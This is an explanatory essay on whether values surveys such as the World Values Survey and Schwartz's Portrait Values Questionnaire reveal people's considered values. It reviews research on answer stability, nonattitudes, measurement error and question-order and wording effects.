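# Do values surveys show what people would value on reflection?

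## What values surveys ask and what considered values would be

A values survey is a questionnaire about how important people find general goals, or how justifiable they find certain acts. Social scientists have run such surveys across most of the world since the early 1980s, and the answers differ enormously between countries. Inglehart and Welzel (2010) report in *Changing Mass Priorities* that 98 percent of people in some traditional countries say God is very important in their lives, compared with 3 percent in some secular ones.

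Anyone who reads such numbers as a record of what different peoples want is making two claims. The first is that the answer expresses something lasting, so that the same person would give it again next year. The second is that she would stand by it if she knew more and had thought the matter through. These claims need separate evidence, because people can repeat an answer all their lives and still be wrong about what they would want on reflection.

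### Two instruments

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and ran seven waves up to 2020, in almost 120 societies with nearly 95 percent of the world's population. An eighth wave started in January 2024, and fieldwork is planned into 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* project description. In each country, interviewers give a standard questionnaire to a representative national sample.

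Interviewers for the seventh wave of the World Values Survey ask respondents to rate nineteen acts, including cheating on taxes, divorce, abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). They also acknowledge that most people care about both freedom and equality, then ask which matters more if the respondent has to choose.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed survey answers into a map that places each country at one point along two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The axis from survival to self-expression values measures how free individuals are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

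*Inglehart's values* lists the ten indicators that go into the map. The traditional axis uses the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities people want children to learn. The survival axis uses happiness, signing petitions, the justifiability of homosexuality, trust in other people, and a choice among national goals such as keeping order or protecting free speech. Several of these are not values in any ordinary sense. Happiness is a state, trust is largely a belief about how others behave, and signing a petition is an action. A country's place on the map is therefore not a summary of what its people think matters most, though the indicators may still describe societies well.

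The other instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, recommended a 21-item version for the European Social Survey, which compares European countries. Each item is a short portrait of a person. One begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her," and adds that she likes to do things her own way. The respondent is not told that the portraits are about values. She ticks one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", to show how much the person is like her.

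Behind the portraits is a theory of ten basic values, which Schwartz derived from the needs of individuals, of social interaction and of groups.

| Basic value | Central goal | What a typical portrait describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Wanting to be rich |
| Achievement | Success by showing competence | Wanting to be admired for one's abilities |
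| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Seeking every chance of fun |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Looking for adventure |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Making one's own decisions |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Wanting justice even for strangers |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Helping those around one |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Doing what one's religion requires |
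| Conformity | Restraint of whatever might upset others or break rules | Following rules when nobody is watching |
| Security | Safety and stability | Wanting one's country safe from threats |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Adjacent values, such as power and achievement, are compatible, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when pursuing one's own success gets in the way of helping others.

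The questionnaire measures how people prioritize their values. Some people say that nearly every portrait is like them and others say that few are, so analysts have to correct for this difference. One correction Schwartz offers is to subtract a person's average answer over all 21 items from her average on the items for a given value. If higher numbers mean greater similarity, someone who averages 5 on the power items and 5 overall scores 0 on power, while someone who averages 4 on power and 3 overall scores +1. The second person gave power a lower raw rating but ranks it higher relative to her other values. The corrected scores don't show how much any value matters to a person in absolute terms.

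### Values, attitudes and preferences

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. An attitude is narrower, an evaluation of a particular act, object or situation. A preference is narrower still and ranks options, as when someone favors the job with shorter hours. By these definitions, the World Values Survey's questions about justifiable acts measure attitudes. Different values can lead to the same attitude. One person may reject euthanasia out of religious tradition and another out of concern for frail patients whom relatives might pressure, and both would answer 1, "never justifiable." Schwartz therefore calls it hazardous to infer people's basic priorities from a handful of opinions.

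The two questionnaires also don't separate what people value for itself from what they value as a means. Someone values a thing for itself if she would want it even if it led to nothing else, and as a means if she wants it for what it brings. Schwartz counts only goals as values, whereas the psychologist Milton Rokeach also counted ways of behaving that promote goals. But a goal can itself be a means, as wealth is for most people who want to be rich.

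Schwartz criticizes the questions about national goals because the answers can depend on political circumstances as well as values. An intolerant member of a fringe group might choose "protecting freedom of speech", which looks like a tolerant answer, because he fears what the government would do to him. Something similar may have happened in Israel, where the people most in favor of giving citizens more say in government decisions were those who put conformity, security and tradition first. Schwartz suggests that this was because the government of the day was pursuing policies that conservative groups detested. If so, a change of government could have reversed their answer without changing anything they valued for its own sake.

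Better information should also change what people value as a means more than what they value as an end. Someone who values something only as a means has reason to stop valuing it on learning that it doesn't work, but it is much less clear what fact would give a parent reason to stop caring about her children.

### From question to answer

Survey researchers can check a respondent's age against a birth certificate, but they have no such record for an attitude. As the psychologists Fritz Strack and Norbert Schwarz (2007) explain in *Asking Questions*, they therefore assume that respondents have immediate access to their own true attitudes. Users of the data often make the same assumption. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned individual answers from the World Values Survey into descriptions of people's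 values, and used these to have language models predict how a country's population would answer other questions. The assumption does little harm when the goal is to predict more survey answers, but it matters more when the goal is to learn what people would ultimately stand behind.

The psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski described answering a survey question as a process of four steps, rather than simply looking up an answer: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Effortmark's *Book review* of their work sets out the smaller operations within each step. A woman asked by an interviewer how justifiable euthanasia is, for example, would interpret the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment and give an answer.

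A respondent has to understand the question. "Euthanasia" on the card could mean a lethal injection or switching off a ventilator, so two people who agree about both acts may give different numbers because they pictured different ones. The portraits can also be hard to interpret. The European Social Survey's coordinating team objected that an item pairing wanting an exciting life with liking risks asks two questions, since a cautious person may well want the excitement but not the risk. Schwartz replied that respondents found it hard to picture a real person from a single sentence, and that his team had reworded the pairs until hardly anyone found them inconsistent.

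Next, some relevant thoughts come to the respondent's mind, but never all of them. She may remember her father's last weeks, a sermon, or a news report about a clinic. Each supplies a consideration, which is a reason to favour one side of the issue. She fills in any gaps in her memory.

Then she combines the considerations that have come to mind into a judgment. If she settled the question years ago, she may only need to recall her answer. Otherwise she forms an answer on the spot from only some of the relevant considerations, and a different set might have led her to a different one.

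Last, she turns the judgment into a number, without guidance on whether "yes, in hopeless cases" is a 6 or an 8. She may also adjust the answer to make a better impression, though Schwartz cites work from Finland and Israel in which people prone to flattering self-description were no more likely than others to call values important. World Values Survey interviewers explain that there are no right or wrong answers. They are not allowed to read out "don't know" or "hard to say", and record such a reply only if the respondent volunteers it. For a person without a view, picking a number is easier. A tired or bored respondent can cut any of the four steps short.

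So things other than a lasting value can influence an answer in several ways, and features of the questionnaire affect which of them do. Wording, format and context all have strong effects, according to *Self-reports*, a review of the research. The same problem affects comparisons between groups. *Measurement*, a paper on ageing, warns that a difference between old and young respondents may be a true difference, a difference in how they arrive at answers, or an unknown mixture of the two, and the argument is not specific to age.

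The answers are still informative. Schwartz reports links between value scores and voting, religious observance and choice of career. Among Israeli students, for instance, 47 studying economics or business averaged 3.54 on power, on the six-point scale, against 2.66 for 36 in the humanities. The groups are small, but the gap is large and in the direction he predicted, which is good evidence that the portraits pick up motives people now have. It doesn't show whether the economics students would still want power and money after thinking hard about it.

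Schwartz writes that he used portraits because few people spend time in everyday life considering what is and isn't important to them. Asked directly, some have no clear answer, and those who do think hard may be puzzled or disturbed by what they conclude. Comparing oneself with others is more familiar, and respondents get through all 21 portraits in five or six minutes, about fifteen seconds each. This is a sensible way to collect data from people of every age and level of schooling, but it works partly because respondents don't have to do the kind of reflection that might change their answers.

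### Considered values and a one-actor future

Considered values, or reflective values, are what a person would value after informed and careful reflection. Idealisation is the procedure that is supposed to take her there from her present values by giving her more facts and time and reducing errors in her reasoning. Suppose a man who says that criminals should suffer learned how prisons affect the people in them, heard the best arguments for and against retribution, and had a year to think. His views about punishment at the end of that year would be part of his considered values. They would still be his own, and they need not be admirable. Nobody has watched anyone complete such a process, so claims about considered values are always partly conjecture. Philosophers also disagree about which improvements the procedure should include and whether it has a single end point.

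A one-actor future is a long-term future in which one person or group, such as a government, a company or a single ruler, decides how resources are used. That actor's values would matter a great deal. The differences between people's survey answers may be an unreliable estimate of how much would depend on who the actor was, because a respondent has a few seconds and no stake in the result. An actor with vast resources would have good advisers and as much time as it wanted, and might act on its conclusions rather than on the survey answers it would give today. Its possible conclusions could vary less than survey answers do, if much of the disagreement rests on mistakes of fact, or more, if careful thought takes people further in the directions they already lean. The actor might also never reflect at all, in which case today's answers would be the better guide.

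### Stability and endorsement

The two properties of an answer, whether the person would repeat it and whether she would endorse it on reflection, combine into four cases.

| | Would endorse today's answer on reflection | Would not endorse today's answer on reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stable:** gives much the same answer each time | A nurse has put honesty with patients first for thirty years. She knows what it has cost her and would choose it again. | A man has despised a neighbouring people since childhood and says so whenever anyone asks. His contempt rests on false stories about them. |
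| **Unstable:** the answer changes from one occasion to the next | A woman calls euthanasia unjustifiable in spring and justifiable today, depending on which parent's death she remembers. Thinking about both, she would settle on today's answer. | A commuter has never thought about prostitution. He condemns it today because of an article he read on the train, and by autumn he has shifted. On reflection he would disown today's answer. |

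The man with the lifelong prejudice would look very reliable in a repeated survey because his answer never changes. But he may never have learned a fact that could change it, and we don't know whether he would give the same answer if he did. Some people keep their contempt after learning that the stories behind it were false. Their attitude then belongs in the left-hand column because they endorse it on reflection, even though that doesn't make it decent.

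The woman who wavers about euthanasia changes her answer because each interview brings to mind only half of the considerations she holds, though she would look like someone with no real view. On reflection, she would consider both halves together. Answers can also change for other reasons, including the lack of any view and measurement error, and nobody can tell the reason from two conflicting answers alone.

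Repeating a survey helps with the rows of the table but hardly at all with the columns. Schwartz had students fill in the portraits twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany, and found correlations between .62 and .88 for the ten values. The answers were fairly stable over those few weeks, and both the nurse and the prejudiced man would have given stable answers. National averages are even more stable. Inglehart and Welzel report correlations of .92 and .95 between countries' positions on the two axes of the map in successive waves, though they note that most attitudes in such surveys are far less stable. But an average can stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions, so researchers have to survey the same people again to find out whether this happens.

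## How far people repeat their answers when asked again

To find out whether individuals keep their answers, researchers run a panel, in which they ask the same people the same questions two or more times. They usually report either the share of people who gave the same answer or a retest correlation, which is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers to the same question. A retest correlation of 1 means that everybody kept their position relative to everybody else. A correlation of 0 means that someone's earlier answer doesn't help predict their later one.

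Most attempts to explain how consistently people repeat their answers concern political opinions, because American election researchers were already re-interviewing the same people in the 1940s. Their competing explanations also apply to values.

### Half the answers change

In January 1980 interviewers asked a sample of Americans whether their country should try hard to get along with Russia, and whether the government should cut services to spend less. They asked the same people again in June. Only 45 to 55 percent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance (Zaller and Feldman, 1992, *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*).

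The two political scientists got these percentages by sorting a seven-point scale into two sides and a middle, and counting "unsure" as a separate answer. Their full breakdown shows that few people switched sides, about 13 percent on Russia and about 10 percent on government services. Most of the other changes were into or out of the middle and "unsure". On services, 5 percent switched in each direction, so the switches cancelled out in the national totals.

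### Answers without a view

The political scientist Philip Converse had found something similar in a panel that ran from 1956 to 1960. He reported in 1964 that about 65% of people took the same side of a typical policy question two years later, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute that followed, reports retest correlations mostly between .3 and .5.

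Converse doubted that people were changing their minds, because their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If they had been, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, since there was less time for change. The share of people giving each answer also hardly changed, so nearly equal numbers would have had to switch in each direction.

He proposed instead that the public consists of two groups, people who hold fixed views and people who answer at random. Suppose 20 percent of people hold a fixed view, half of them on each side, and the remaining 80 percent toss a coin at every interview. Then everyone with a view and half of the coin tossers, 60 percent of people in total, will give the same answer twice. The correlation between any two interviews will be .20 however far apart they are, because the people with views always repeat their answers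 and the coin tossers' answers in one interview are unrelated to their answers in another.

Converse's model also makes a prediction that could easily have failed. If people switch sides between the first and second interviews, the model implies that they are answering at random, so their second answer should not help predict their third. On a question about the role of government in housing and electric power, the model predicted the correlations between answers almost perfectly. On other questions the fit was close but not exact, and Converse supposed that a small number of people were really changing their minds. In the most extreme case, the analysis implied that up to 80 percent of respondents had no position.

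Converse called such an answer a nonattitude, meaning that the person giving it has no view on the matter. People might give one to hide their ignorance or to oblige the interviewer. Smith collects some independent evidence that this happens. In a 1978 American survey, 4.7 percent of respondents answered "don't know" to a question with a scale from liberal to conservative when interviewers didn't mention that option, compared with 22.4 percent when they did. In an older local survey, between 14 and 47 percent of people who couldn't define a term in a question gave an opinion on the question anyway. Since World Values Survey interviewers may not offer "don't know", their data probably contain some hidden nonattitudes too.

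People can have a view on an issue without knowing basic facts about it. In a Gallup poll that Smith cites, 96 percent of respondents had an opinion about how important a balanced budget was, while 25 percent didn't know whether the current budget was balanced. Someone can think that governments should live within their means without knowing whether this one does. Smith also objects that Converse separated attitudes from nonattitudes too sharply. A respondent who first thinks about an issue during the interview may still give an answer that reflects her reaction to it, and it is unclear whether that counts as a nonattitude.

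### Steady views behind vague questions

Achen (1975) reanalysed Converse's data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing almost all of the inconsistency to vague questions and answer categories rather than to the respondents. On this account, people have steady attitudes, and the changes in their answers are measurement error, meaning variation that does not come from what the researchers want to measure. A man who would like a slightly tougher line on Russia might mark 5 in January and 4 in June because nobody has told him what a 5 means.

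With three interviews, researchers can estimate how much of the variation is error. The usual formula is

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

where r12 is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the underlying attitude. The formula assumes that each answer is the attitude plus a random error, that errors at different interviews are unrelated, and that the attitude at the third interview depends on the first only by way of the second.

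If reliability has the same value, R, at all three interviews, random error multiplies each correlation between people's actual attitudes by R. If s12 and s23 are those correlations for neighboring interviews, the observed correlations are r12 = R × s12, r23 = R × s23, and r13 = R × s12 × s23. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives R.

If r12 and r23 are both .60 for a question and r13 is .55, the question's reliability is .60 × .60 / .55, or about .65. Dividing the observed correlations by this figure gives the correlations between the attitudes themselves, which are .92 for neighboring interviews and .84 from the first to the third. So a retest correlation of .60 is compatible with attitudes that hardly change, measured with a question that adds a good deal of noise. It need not mean that people barely know what they think.

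The estimate works because r13 is only slightly lower than r12. If the passage of time lowered the correlations, r13 should be much lower, since it spans twice the time. Whatever lowers them must therefore come and go between interviews. The formula counts all of it as error, without any information about what it is. Zaller and Feldman complained that this "error" typically made up half or more of the variation in answers, and that the word had become another name for variation nobody could explain.

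### Conflicting considerations

Their own explanation was that most people have too many views rather than none. Someone deciding about defense spending may think of one consideration, such as waste at the Pentagon, or of another, such as a threat from abroad. Their theory has three axioms:

- The ambivalence axiom: on most issues, most people hold considerations that point in opposite directions.
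- The response axiom: people answer a question by averaging whichever considerations are salient to them at that moment.
- The accessibility axiom: chance helps to determine which considerations come to mind, and those a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to.

Zaller and Feldman tested these ideas in 1987, when interviewers questioned 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. The interviewers also asked what had come to mind. One respondent, a teacher, gave opposite answers in the two interviews but showed no sign of doubt in either. In May the teacher emphatically wanted more government services, saying schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts, saying government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools.

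Many people had reasons for both sides of an issue. When interviewers asked people, right after they answered, what had gone through their minds, 36 to 48 percent showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. Among people told to stop and think before answering, about 75 percent did. People with mixed reasons were also more likely to change their answers. Among those who gave their reasons after answering, 87 to 96 percent of people whose remarks all favored one side repeated their answer, compared with 50 to 59 percent of those whose remarks split evenly. Only 7 to 11 people on each issue had evenly split remarks, however.

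The measure of ambivalence predicted who would change their answers when it covered both interviews, but hardly did so when it covered only one. People like the teacher apparently see an issue one way at a time and don't notice that their views conflict, so asking respondents how sure they are won't reliably identify those who will give a different answer next month.

The evidence is weaker for reasons people gave before answering, which correlated with their answers at only .31 to .57, compared with .67 to .83 for reasons they gave afterwards. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to mistakes in classifying the remarks. People asked for their reasons afterwards may also have been partly defending what they had just said.

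### Why the correlations can't decide

People who answer by sampling from conflicting considerations can produce exactly the correlations that Achen's approach attributes to steady attitudes and vague questions. For example, half of a population might carry considerations that are 81 percent in favor of some policy, while the other half carries considerations that are 81 percent against it. At each interview, everyone draws three considerations at random and reports how many are in favor. Differences between the two halves then account for 65 percent of the variation in answers, and chance in which considerations they draw accounts for the other 35 percent. If 4 percent of each half switch to the other half between interviews, as experience changes the considerations they carry, the correlations are .60 between consecutive interviews and .55 between the first and the third.

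These numbers are the same as in the worked example above, but here each answer accurately reports what the person had in mind. Only the average of the answers she would give over many interviews stays stable. Zaller and Feldman make the same point with shares of 80 and 20 percent and one consideration per answer.

The two accounts predict the same rate of repeated answers but differ about what a better survey would find. A clearer question should reveal people's attitudes if they have steady ones and the original question was vague. But if they have only a stock of considerations, asking many times would show how often each one comes to mind, not how much it matters. A person might think of welfare cheats four times as often as hungry children because newspapers write more about the cheats, and still decide that the children matter more when she compares the two.

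### Averages, parties and "what goes with what"

In 2008 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, so that random errors in opposite directions would cancel. Measured this way, most of the public had stable opinions, and knowledgeable people's opinions were only a little more stable than others'. That small gap fits Achen's account, because both groups answer the same vague questions.

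However, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) point out in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* that averaging removes random noise from any source. The imaginary population above would also look very stable if researchers averaged its answers to ten questions that drew on the same stock of considerations. To try to separate the explanations, Freeder and colleagues used a difference between people that Converse had suggested, which was whether they knew "what goes with what", or which positions belong to which political camp. Respondents counted as knowing this for an issue if they placed the more liberal candidate or party to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews.

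Researchers averaged people's answers to four questions on economic policy in an American panel from 1972 to 1976. The retest correlation was .36 among people who had placed the candidates correctly on none of the issues and .88 among those who had placed them correctly on all four. Across six such comparisons in the United States and Britain, the correlations averaged .34 and .82. Averaging four questions instead of using one raised the correlation by only .18. The same person also gave more stable answers on issues where she knew the parties' positions than on issues where she didn't, which rules out general attentiveness or age as the explanation.

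Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. I find this hard to reconcile with Achen's strongest claim, since everyone answered the same questions. But measurement error may still matter, because people who don't follow politics may also find a scale from "fewer services" to "more services" harder to interpret.

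Their result also applies less to abortion and to busing children to desegregate schools, where even people who couldn't place the parties had moderately stable views. Values surveys ask more about matters like abortion than about the details of economic policy, so the lowest of these figures probably understate how stable answers to those surveys are.

### The same question twice within minutes

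The panels leave weeks or years between interviews, and respondents may learn something in the meantime. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, largely avoided this problem by repeating a question within a single survey, with a few similar questions in between. Typically, respondents chose between two hypothetical candidates, each described by a list of attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent of people chose differently the second time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had chosen at random. Respondents don't seem to notice the repetition, since none of the 9,472 people in earlier surveys with this design mentioned it.

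Improving the questions did little to make people's answers more stable. Jenke and King compared four older election questions with improved versions and found no statistically significant difference in stability for any of them. They also put the same question immediately before both copies of a repeated question, so that the same considerations would be fresh each time, and this made almost no difference either. That result counts somewhat against Zaller and Feldman's account, but one preceding question controls only a little of what a person thinks about when answering.

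Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in human choice. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote in four separate races. Picking A every time gave the best expected result, but 45 percent of respondents didn't do so. Some may have been hedging out of habit, but these respondents still varied their choices when the reasons they were given stayed the same.

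If a person picks a given option with probability p each time, independently, the chance that two answers differ is 2p(1 − p). A 23 percent rate of changed answers would arise if everyone picked their preferred option about 87 percent of the time, or if 46 percent of people chose at random with equal chances and the rest always gave the same answer. The average is therefore compatible both with Converse's picture of the public and with one in which nearly everybody has a view but reports it slightly inconsistently.

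People who spent about two seconds on a question were no more consistent than if they had tossed a coin. Instability fell quickly as they took longer, then levelled off at around 22 percent after about ten seconds. But this result concerns attention to a short question, and nobody in these experiments had days to think or new facts to consider.

### How much of the change lasts

A person who gives a different answer when asked again may have changed her mind for good, or she may later return to her earlier answer. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three interviews to tell these apart for 183 measures of attitudes and behavior in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Each panel of respondents covered four years between 2006 and 2014.

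If people revise their views and keep the revisions, the best guess at someone's third answer is her second, and the first adds nothing. If people have a settled tendency and merely fluctuate around it, the best guess is the average of her first two answers. The two sociologists combined these ideas in one equation:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The weight φ is .5 if people only fluctuate, and it rises towards 1 as more of the change lasts. The correlations of .60, .60 and .55 in the earlier example would give a φ of about .59.

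Most of the 183 estimates fell between .5 and .6, and about 40 percent of the items showed no evidence of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have given the new answer again at the third interview. Instead, 147 did, so about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. Lasting change affected less than 1 percent of people on most items and no more than 5 percent on any item.

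Questions about gay rights were an exception, as all six showed lasting change during years when prominent politicians changed their positions. Views on premarital sex also showed some lasting change, as did views on whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves, a subject the World Values Survey also covers. On a minority of items, the changes were concentrated among people under about 30.

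Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that the method can't distinguish measurement error from a real but short-lived change of mind. They also stress that a settled tendency need not be a strong opinion. Someone who answers almost at random around a fixed average fits the same model as someone with a firm conviction, and only β distinguishes them.

Changes that are small over four years can add up over a lifetime. If 1 percent of people made a lasting change every two years, and nobody did so twice, about a fifth would have changed after forty years. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023), which uses six long-running panels, questions the conclusion that lasting change is rare in adults. It cites growing evidence that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. A later paper, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal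 Culture*, attributes the disagreement to researchers testing whether people change, when they should also have measured how much.

### Retests of values

Schwartz's basic values are broader than policy opinions, so people might hold on to them longer. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016), Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire to 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* followed teenagers for three years, using a later version of Schwartz's theory, which has 19 values. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, a study of German panels, also describes earlier work by Anat Bardi and colleagues on Australian adults.

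| People | Time between answers | Retest correlations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students in Israel and Germany (Schwartz) | Two or six weeks | .62 to .88 |
| Young adults (Vecchione and colleagues) | Four years | .69 on average, then .77 |
| Australian adults (Bardi and colleagues) | Two years | .26 for power to .58 for self-direction |
| Teenagers (*Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*) | Three years | .30 to .56 |

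The young adults' correlations over four years were about as high as the students' over a few weeks. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that much of the inconsistency appears within a few weeks and that little lasting change follows. Converse noticed the same pattern in political opinions, though those were much less stable.

The correlations for values are higher partly because of how researchers calculate the scores. Each of the ten value scores is an average of answers about two or three portraits, whereas many of the political correlations are for single questions. So the raw figures alone don't show that values are deeper or firmer than opinions.

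The Australian correlations are much lower, over a shorter period, so it would be unwise to quote a single figure for the stability of values. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) used a better sample, a national one of 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75. They followed these people for three years and found their value priorities highly stable. The main exception was women's conservation values (tradition, conformity and security), whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined. But much of the longitudinal evidence on adults covers short periods and uses convenience samples, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*.

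A retest correlation for one value compares people with each other. Researchers can also compare each person's whole ranking of values with their own earlier ranking. Among the teenagers, the average correlation between the two rankings was .66. It was .45 after removing the order typical of the group. This adjustment matters because most people rank kindness to friends above power over others, so a teenager who does so twice shows little about what is distinctive in her own values.

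Retest correlations can also stay high when everyone changes together. If a war made all respondents care more about security by the same amount, the correlation wouldn't fall. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a twelve-year panel study, lists the causes of value change in adults that Schwartz suggested: events such as wars and economic crises, physical decline with age, and turning points such as becoming a parent. One-off surveys find that older people care more about conservation values, but can't show whether people come to care more about those values as they age or whether the older generation always did.

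Lake and colleagues reported in 2025 that the values people consider more important are more stable. If that holds up, people's answers are most repeatable for the values they say they care about most, and a change in their lowest-ranked values shouldn't worry us much.

### Judgments about particular cases

A general value doesn't settle what to do when two values conflict, so some researchers have retested situated judgments, which are judgments about what to do, or which value comes first, in a specific case described to people. In a 2022 study by the philosophers Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, people judged the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In these dilemmas, harming one person would save several others. The correlation between the first and second ratings was .66, and people revised 14 percent of their judgments. A rating can move by a point or two without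 changing the verdict, so the correlation makes people look less consistent than the share of revised judgments does.

A person's moral outlook has little time to develop in one week, yet the correlation of .66 over that period is below the average of .77 that Vecchione and colleagues found for values over four years. This difference doesn't establish that people know their values better than they know what to do. A single dilemma has no other questions to average out its noise, and the two kinds of study involved different people and different scales.

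In a 2025 study, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants returned for several sessions, in which some of the pairs came up again. On average, they changed between 6 and 20 percent of their repeated choices, and they changed more often when the two patients' claims were more evenly matched.

By the formula above, the lowest of these rates corresponds to choosing the same patient about 97 percent of the time, and the highest to about 89 percent. Coin tossing would give 50 percent. We would also expect rates like these if people saw considerations on both sides. A small difference in which considerations a participant notices can reverse her choice when the two sides are balanced, but it matters little when nearly every consideration favors one patient.

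Keswani and colleagues also fitted simple models of each participant's decisions to see which features of the patients affected their choices. For several participants, the model changed between sessions, which means they had begun to weigh the patients' claims differently rather than just making occasional slips. Others changed some of their choices without any clear shift of that kind. Treating both kinds of change as noise around a fixed preference would misdescribe the people whose priorities had changed.

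Many participants dropped out before the final session. If those who left were less interested and less consistent than those who stayed, the true rate of change is higher than reported. Jenke and King raise the same worry about panels in general, which is one reason they repeated their questions within a single survey.

### What repetition leaves open

In the study by Freeder and colleagues, the people whose answers were most stable knew where their party stood and agreed with it. Some of them probably cared about the issue first and chose a party that shared their view. Others may have adopted whatever position their party took. Freeder and colleagues say they can't tell which came first. The order didn't matter for their purpose, but it affects whether stable answers reflect considered values, because a person who only follows her party might drop the position if she examined the arguments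 for it, or if the party dropped it.

Lasting change is also hard to interpret. Americans who came to support gay marriage between 2006 and 2014 and kept that view may have met gay couples, thought about fairness, or followed politicians they trusted. Kiley and Vaisey's φ is high in each case. It would be just as high if people had turned against gay marriage because of a false story they kept believing.

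Changing an answer can also be a sign that someone is thinking well. A participant in the kidney study might favor younger patients in her first two sessions, then realize before the third that she has ignored how long the older patients have been waiting, and take it into account from then on. Her reversed choices would make her look less reliable than a participant who never thought about it. If researchers averaged her answers over all the sessions to remove noise, they would give the choices she now considers mistakes as much weight as the ones that replaced them.

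## How wording, order and framing change answers

Researchers who re-interview people normally repeat the question word for word, so a retest can't show how much an answer depends on the wording. A woman's answers might look stable because she tells interviewers every year that divorce is justifiable, even though she would have said the opposite every year if the previous question had been about children.

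Experiments can detect the effects of wording, order and framing. Researchers write two versions of a questionnaire and randomly assign one to each respondent. In a large sample, the two groups start out with nearly the same mix of opinions, moods and schooling, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the questionnaire must be the cause. By contrast, when one person changes her answer between January and June, the cause could be the news, a conversation, a mistake or a change of heart. Because each respondent in an experiment usually sees only one version, researchers can't tell which individuals would have answered the other version differently.

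### The order of questions

In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether their country should let in communist reporters, who would send news home, and 37 percent said yes. They first asked another group whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters, and 73 percent of that group then agreed that the United States should let in communist reporters.

The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. People who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters see that it would be unfair for America to refuse Russian ones. Stark, Silber and colleagues explain in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2018) that this can happen only if respondents accept the norm, prefer one side to the other, and don't already think of fairness when they answer the first question.

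Stark and colleagues tested the explanation with two questions about whether labor unions and businesses should be allowed to give money to political campaigns. In 1947, 14 percent of Americans supported business contributions when asked about businesses first, and 24 percent did when asked about unions first. Support for union contributions fell from 23 to 16 percent when the union question came second. Between 2013 and 2015, asking about unions first still raised support for business contributions by about 4 to 6 percentage points in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, where people preferred unions to businesses. It didn't change support significantly in Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people had no clear preference, as the explanation predicts.

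Question order also affects answers about abortion, a topic covered by the World Values Survey. In 1979, 61 percent of Americans said that abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children, but only 48 percent said so when they were first asked about abortion in cases where the baby is likely to have a serious defect. Stark and colleagues found a significant drop like this in 12 of 14 recent samples. Support fell from 80 to 60 percent in one German sample and from 80 to 72 percent in Canada, so a gap of about 12 points between the two samples appeared only when the question came second.

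Nobody has a good explanation for the abortion result. Respondents might assume that the later question excludes pregnancies with a likely defect, because the interviewer has already asked about those. But when other researchers asked people for their reasons, none mentioned birth defects. Wanting no more children might also seem a weak reason after a serious defect, as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. But support also fell in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people accepted abortion about equally in both cases, so neither explanation should apply there. People with more schooling were no less affected by question order in either experiment.

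### "Forbid", "not allow" and "freedom"

In a study published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether their country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "allow" them. A government that doesn't allow a speech forbids it, but far more people opposed allowing the speeches than favored forbidding them. According to Macmillan's textbook page *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

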